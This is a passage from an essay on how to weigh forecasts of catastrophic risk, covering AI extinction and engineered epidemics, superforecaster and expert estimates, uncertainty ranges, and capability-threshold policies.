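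Ord and colleagues consider the objection that nobody can prove dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that, since there is no plausible way it could, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel. They add that a second, independent argument for safety reduces the doubt but can't remove it. They also apply their argument to their own paper, noting that even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and we should take reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate rises to about one in ten million.

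These replies address the pencil example, but a difficulty remains with P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues accept that we have very little idea what it is for the Large Hadron Collider. A guess of 1% produces an answer a thousand times higher than a guess of 0.001%, and past errors in the physics give no basis for choosing between them. Likewise, missed capability forecasts are evidence that forecasters reason badly about AI progress, but not of how dangerous AI is if they do. For AI, the guess can at least be based on existing estimates, such as the experts' or the 1% that superforecasters gave on the assumption of AGI by 2070.

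A related worry is Pascal's mugging, in which someone describes a disaster so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify any precaution. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this worry doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of the experts' 3% and arguably of the superforecasters' 0.38%, but not of the estimate of one in a million by 2030.

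### What to do with the estimates

One response to the missed forecasts is to raise the estimates of catastrophe. The calculations above suggest raising the superforecasters' estimate of AI extinction by 2100 from 0.38% to between 1% and 2.3%, depending on how much one trusts the experts. A commenter on FRI's announcement adds that Samotsvety and Metaculus, which have strong general forecasting records, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admits that this is a very small sample, and Samotsvety also underestimated progress on MATH. If raising the estimates is a mistake, it will divert money and attention to AI from other dangers. Nuclear war is the clearest example, since the superforecasters gave it a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, almost twice their figure for a catastrophe caused by AI.

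That may matter less than it sounds, because people who disagreed about the numbers often agreed about what to do. When FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. In the later project, one sceptic saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'".

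Another response is to keep the central estimates but widen the uncertainty in both directions. The forecasters were too low on test scores and too high on laboratory help, so perhaps they know less than they thought. Righetti already presents his estimates of bioterrorism this way, with a low, a central and a high figure. But widening the range can raise the average risk even when the central estimate stays the same. Suppose someone keeps 0.3% as her central estimate of the yearly epidemic risk and gives it a 90% range from 0.03% to 3%. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve on a log scale, the average of all the values she considers possible is 0.8%. Anyone who multiplies risk by deaths to decide how much to spend on prevention should use the average, so for that purpose the wider range has nearly tripled the risk. If the original forecasters were well informed, the wider range also throws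 away what they knew, and it may be too wide to guide decisions.

A government or company could instead leave the estimates as they are and act when tests show that AI has reached a dangerous capability, which doesn't require agreement on the chance of extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues found that evaluations of dangerous capabilities mattered to both of their groups, and that sceptics who were unmoved by theoretical arguments said they would respond to real demonstrations. In the virology survey, experts thought that safeguards could bring the risk back close to its original level, so acting after a threshold is crossed could still help.

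This approach depends on the tests. If a test measures the wrong thing, as a written virology test may when the concern is what novices can do in a laboratory, developers will restrict models that add little danger. If nobody runs the test in time, the safeguards will be late. When a model first beat the median virologist, more than a year passed before anyone knew. There may also be dangers that nobody has thought to test for, and a rough estimate is the only warning available for those.

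The last option is to give the numbers very little weight. The best evidence for it comes from a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked for the chance of extinction as odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of a percentage, the estimates were about a million times lower. An FRI employee, replying to comments on the institute's announcement, expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. But nobody had tested that, and an effect a thousand times smaller would still be large enough to turn the superforecasters' 0.38% into the experts' 3%.

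Question wording may affect forecasts of epidemics as well. In 2022, the superforecasters' medians for biological attacks with more than 100,000 deaths implied about 0.19 expected attacks by 2050, or 0.7% a year. In the winter of 2024–25, the estimate in FRI's survey was 0.3% a year for all human-caused epidemics of that size, including accidents. The second group should have given the higher number, because its question covered more kinds of event and AI had advanced in the meantime.

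If estimates of catastrophe contain information, ignoring them means preparing too little for the risks that forecasters rate highest. Ignoring them also doesn't remove the need for an estimate. A government that spends nothing on preventing engineered epidemics is acting as though the risk is very low, even if no one has written down a figure.
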